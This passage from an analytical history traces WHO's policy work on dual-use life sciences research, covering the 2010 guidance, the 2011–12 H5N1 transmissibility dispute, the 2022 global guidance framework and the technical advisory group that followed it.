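A health agency would want several of these even if nobody ever misused research. The risk assessment methods and the oversight guidelines came closest to addressing the hard part of the problem, deciding which experiments need attention.

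WHO staff went further at a workshop in Singapore in May 2007. In *WHO Perspectives on Life Science Research and Global Health Security*, Pang, Cosivi and Tuerlings (2007) listed reasons why WHO suited the task, including its direct access to health ministries, neutrality and experience with legal instruments. They pointed to the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on preventing the spread of disease, which had been revised and was due to take effect in its new form the next month. Their ideas for the future included a "stepwise approach to develop global regulatory oversight mechanisms" and the registration of dual-use research.

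The model for registration was apparently WHO's platform for registering clinical trials, which the rest of the talk described. WHO wanted researchers to register every trial of a treatment before recruiting the first participant, and to make all 20 required items of information public at once. Governments could have used a similar register of dual-use research to learn about an experiment before it began, and so before any journal received a paper on it. But a public register would also show a would-be attacker where the most sensitive work was going on. It would also depend on researchers recognising their own work as dual-use, so the mousepox team might well not have registered theirs.

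The online consultation ran from June to September 2007, and the Bangkok meeting followed on 10–12 December. WHO and its regional offices for South-East Asia and the Western Pacific chose the countries for the meeting. According to WHO's *Research Policy and Management of Risks in Life Sciences Research* (2008), participants came from public health authorities, national institutes of public health and national laboratories, and scientists, ethicists and research policy experts acted as facilitators. The largely American debate had seldom reached these people. WHO names no security officials in its summary, although threat assessment was the part of the subject health officials knew least about.

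Much of WHO's other outreach dealt with laboratory safety, a more familiar subject. Tuerlings lists six regional workshops on biosafety and laboratory biosecurity between 2006 and 2009. Two in Kenya brought together 21 English-speaking and 24 French-speaking countries.

### The 2010 guidance

After a review group met in Geneva in June 2009, WHO published *Responsible Life Sciences Research for Global Health Security* in 2010. It was meant to inform Member States about the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse and to propose ways of reducing them, though its primary audience was health researchers, laboratory managers and research institutions.

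The guidance's three pillars are research excellence, ethics, and biosafety together with laboratory biosecurity. Strengthening all three is meant to promote responsible research in a country. Oversight of dual-use research has no pillar of its own. The reasoning, as Tuerlings summarized it in October 2010, is that a culture of scientific integrity and excellence is the best protection against both accidents and misuse.

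This is convincing for accidents, since a laboratory with well-trained staff and honest records is likely to have fewer of them. It is less convincing for misuse by outsiders, who can follow a clear, repeatable method as easily as other scientists can.

The self-assessment questionnaire was meant to help a laboratory or country find its weaknesses. South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases tested it in October 2009. Tuerlings charted the results for more than 30 questions, answered on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". WHO planned to follow such assessments with training, shared expertise and examples of good practice. By June 2010 there was also a proposal to use the questionnaire across Kenya.

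A questionnaire costs little money to run, and staff may answer more frankly when no inspector will read the answers. But it records what people believe about their own institution. If nobody there has thought about how someone could misuse a research finding, they may report in good faith that all is well. One pilot also can't show whether the exercise changes how a laboratory chooses or reviews its experiments.

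WHO turned to other organisations for more specific methods. The annexes cover the NSABB's proposed framework for oversight, a decision-making tool from an Australian ethics centre and the CISSM model. WHO did not choose between these, and a country could compare them and take what suited it.

In *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, Smith and Kamradt-Scott, two political scientists at the University of Sydney, call the guidance "anodyne". They note that WHO acknowledged its "important role" as a leader but settled for a "country-based approach". They saw this as typical of an organisation that had said little about dual use until the Fink report appeared.

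The criticism is largely fair. WHO had already asked researchers to do more about misuse in its 2002 genomics report, but the working methods in the 2010 guidance came from elsewhere, and the project's key messages no longer included the more ambitious ideas of 2007.

WHO had reasons for leaving so much to countries. Tuerlings argued that no single system would suit every country or laboratory, which is hard to dispute given how unequal their experience was. The CISSM project summary even recommended that WHO keep to the policy its members had already set.

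### The H5N1 dispute

The country-based approach was tested in 2011, when it emerged that two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people it infects, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. The groups worked with ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. The NSABB advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, and influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

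WHO called a meeting in February 2012. A small group of public health and influenza experts extended the pause but agreed that H5N1 research had to continue (Conkle, 2012, *Public health, influenza experts agree H5N1 research critical*). They also preferred that the full papers be published after a delay. *Nature* and *Science* published the two studies later that year.

The meeting showed that WHO could be useful without the power to give orders. The dispute involved researchers in two countries, an American advisory board and journals read worldwide, so no single government could have settled it for everyone. WHO could at least bring the parties together. But the experts it invited were a narrow group, and Smith and Kamradt-Scott note that both WHO and the NSABB were accused of conflicts of interest.

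The dispute was more damaging to the thinking behind the 2010 guidance. Both groups worked in rich countries with strong research institutions, so a lack of capacity was not the main problem. The dispute also broke out after the experiments were over and the papers written, when the only choices left were about publication and further work. The guidance was about a year old and there is no sign that either laboratory had used the questionnaire, so it would be unfair to say it had failed. But a higher score on research excellence probably would not have led either group to a different decision.

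Afterwards WHO avoided taking on any new responsibility for oversight. According to Smith and Kamradt-Scott, it concentrated on "ad hoc solutions" to this one controversy. In 2012 the United States adopted its own policy, which applied to government-funded research with 15 dangerous agents and toxins and used the Fink committee's seven kinds of experiment.

Smith and Kamradt-Scott thought that funding was the right place for such controls, because a funder can demand a review before there are any results. The policy also seemed unlikely to burden most scientists. The US National Institutes of Health funded more than 50,000 projects, of which fewer than 800 involved the listed agents, and it classed only 10 of its outside projects as dual-use research of concern. But a dangerous experiment on an unlisted germ would not have been among the 800, so those 10 may not have been the right ones.

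The critics therefore ended up relying on national oversight, as WHO did. But Smith and Kamradt-Scott wanted independent review to be a condition of public funding, while WHO left each country to decide how demanding its oversight should be.

### The 2022 framework

WHO returned to the subject in earnest around 2020. In July 2020 it held a two-hour video meeting with science academies and research councils, with an agenda that included lessons from past experience (WHO, *Dual use life science research DUR/C Dialogue with Academies and Councils*, 2020). Expert working groups then drafted material on values, tools, and education and training. Participants at a 2021 consultation adopted the values. They also heard that most people in the life sciences did not see dual use as an immediate priority and that the field still lacked a shared vocabulary (WHO, 2021).

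WHO published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022, with funding from the Canadian government. It is more than 170 pages long and much wider in scope than the earlier documents. WHO distinguishes four sources of risk: accidents, including those during fieldwork or transport; unexpected findings, for which its example is mousepox; applications that do harm nobody foresaw, as might happen if an engineered gene spread through a wild population after regulators had approved its release; and deliberate misuse, as in the anthrax letters.

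The framework also covers risks that don't involve germs. WHO warns that people could misuse neuroscience to manipulate how others think or behave, and that artificial intelligence for drug discovery could also identify toxic molecules. The framework's definition of biosecurity includes data, skills and information, whereas the 2005 draft definition of laboratory biosecurity was about biological materials.

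The three pillars also changed, and are now biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Ethics moved into a separate set of values and principles, each with commitments that should guide policy. The ethical concerns had broadened. The glossary defines social justice as fair access to goods such as rights and privileges, and intergenerational justice as a fair distribution of resources between age groups, often with future generations in mind. These ideas could help a government consider who gains from a line of research and who bears its risks, but they will not settle whether a committee should approve a particular experiment.

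WHO offers tools for ten groups: governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and editors, standard-setting bodies, educators, international organisations, civil society and the private sector. It wants them to act throughout a project, from the first idea and the grant application to publication and use. After the H5N1 controversy, this was an obvious improvement on waiting for a finished paper. Readers can practise on seven invented scenarios, on subjects such as DNA synthesis and mobile laboratories.

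Seven of the ten groups also get a checklist. International organisations do not, so WHO supplied no checklist for bodies like itself.

WHO calls the document the first global, technical and normative framework of its kind, but also says that it is "not intended to be prescriptive" and sets no specific standards for governance. Its reasons are much the same as in 2010: countries differ in their circumstances, resources and priorities, and no international body can be solely responsible for governing biological risks. According to the news agency UNB, WHO also called for technical and financial support for low- and middle-income countries. Without that support, the long document and its checklists may be most useful to governments that already have specialists to work through them.

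### What changed and what the 2005 paper contributed

| | 2005 paper | 2010 guidance | 2022 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | Chiefly the misuse of research; also controls that hold back science | Accidents and deliberate misuse | Accidents, unexpected findings, unforeseen harm from applications, and deliberate misuse |
| Who is responsible | Individual scientists, with some international monitoring | Mainly researchers, laboratory managers and institutions | Ten groups, from governments to civil society |
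| What countries should do | Learn about the issues | Assess their weaknesses and build capacity | Adapt the framework and develop national biorisk management |
| Is it binding? | No | No | No |

Later WHO guidance covered more risks and gave responsibility to more people, but like the 2005 report, it was not legally binding. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, as is a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that aims to keep such weapons from non-state groups. Neither sets out how a laboratory should review a legitimate experiment whose results someone else might misuse.

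The 2005 paper and the 2010 guidance came from the same WHO project, and Tuerlings lists the reports of 2005, 2006 and 2008 among the activities that led up to the guidance. The project's founders had said from the start that it might end in guidance.

The 2005 paper is less closely connected to the 2022 framework. Tuerlings, who had presented the paper to the NSABB, also prepared the framework. But when WHO describes its earlier work in the framework's introduction, it omits the 2005 paper, going from a 1969 resolution and a 1970 report on chemical and biological weapons to its later guidance on responsible research.

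The 2005 paper and the 2022 framework both aim to reduce risks without hampering research that benefits health. The framework also has case studies on synthetic poliovirus and the 1918 influenza virus, the examples WHO's staff were using in 2007. By 2022, however, anyone writing about dual use would have known these cases, and the worry about hampering research was just as common. The framework's definition of dual-use research, as peaceful and beneficial research that someone could intentionally misuse, is also weak evidence of influence because it is close to the wording of the NSABB's charter. These similarities are consistent with influence from the 2005 paper, but they would probably exist without it.

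### The advisory group and work since 2024

To help countries apply the framework, WHO set up a technical advisory group of 20 people, who serve for two years in a personal capacity. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* lists members from countries including Algeria, China, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and the United States. Most work in health, biosafety or research, but one comes from Britain's defence laboratory and another used to advise a UN Security Council committee on weapons of mass destruction. Dual-use decisions need both scientific and security expertise, and the group seems closer to that mix than the 2007 consultation in Bangkok was.

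The group met five times between January 2024 and January 2025. At its June 2024 meeting, according to WHO (2024), it discussed the work of smaller groups, including one on advances in science and technology and one on putting biorisk management into practice. The group can point out gaps and recommend priorities, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment. It may also advise on a "reporting mechanism" for reducing biological risks if WHO asks. This is the closest of its tasks to the monitoring WHO had in mind in 2005, although a reporting mechanism could be anything from a voluntary form to a requirement that states report regularly.

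Much of the recent activity still aims to raise awareness of the problem. In the framework, WHO calls the widespread lack of awareness a "chronic and fundamental challenge", 17 years after it published a paper meant to raise awareness. WHO's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) describes an online meeting in December 2024 that introduced the framework to 66 laboratory scientists and experts in India. The InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research* announced an online course, which is available in several languages and could reach far more people. Attendance figures don't show whether anyone later reviewed an experiment differently.

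WHO has also begun to work with people who make decisions about research. On 30 September 2025 it met major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher, which puts papers online before peer review. WHO's report of the meeting describes how they identify and handle risky papers, such as by asking authors to declare possible dangers. Preprints make this more urgent because a quick check before posting may be the only one before a method is public.

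In February 2026 WHO supplemented the framework with its *Q&A on governing dual-use research*, intended for groups whose roles the framework had covered in less detail. The advisory group contributed through a working group on education and training. Like the framework, the Q&A offers countries support and guidance, which they are free to use as they choose.
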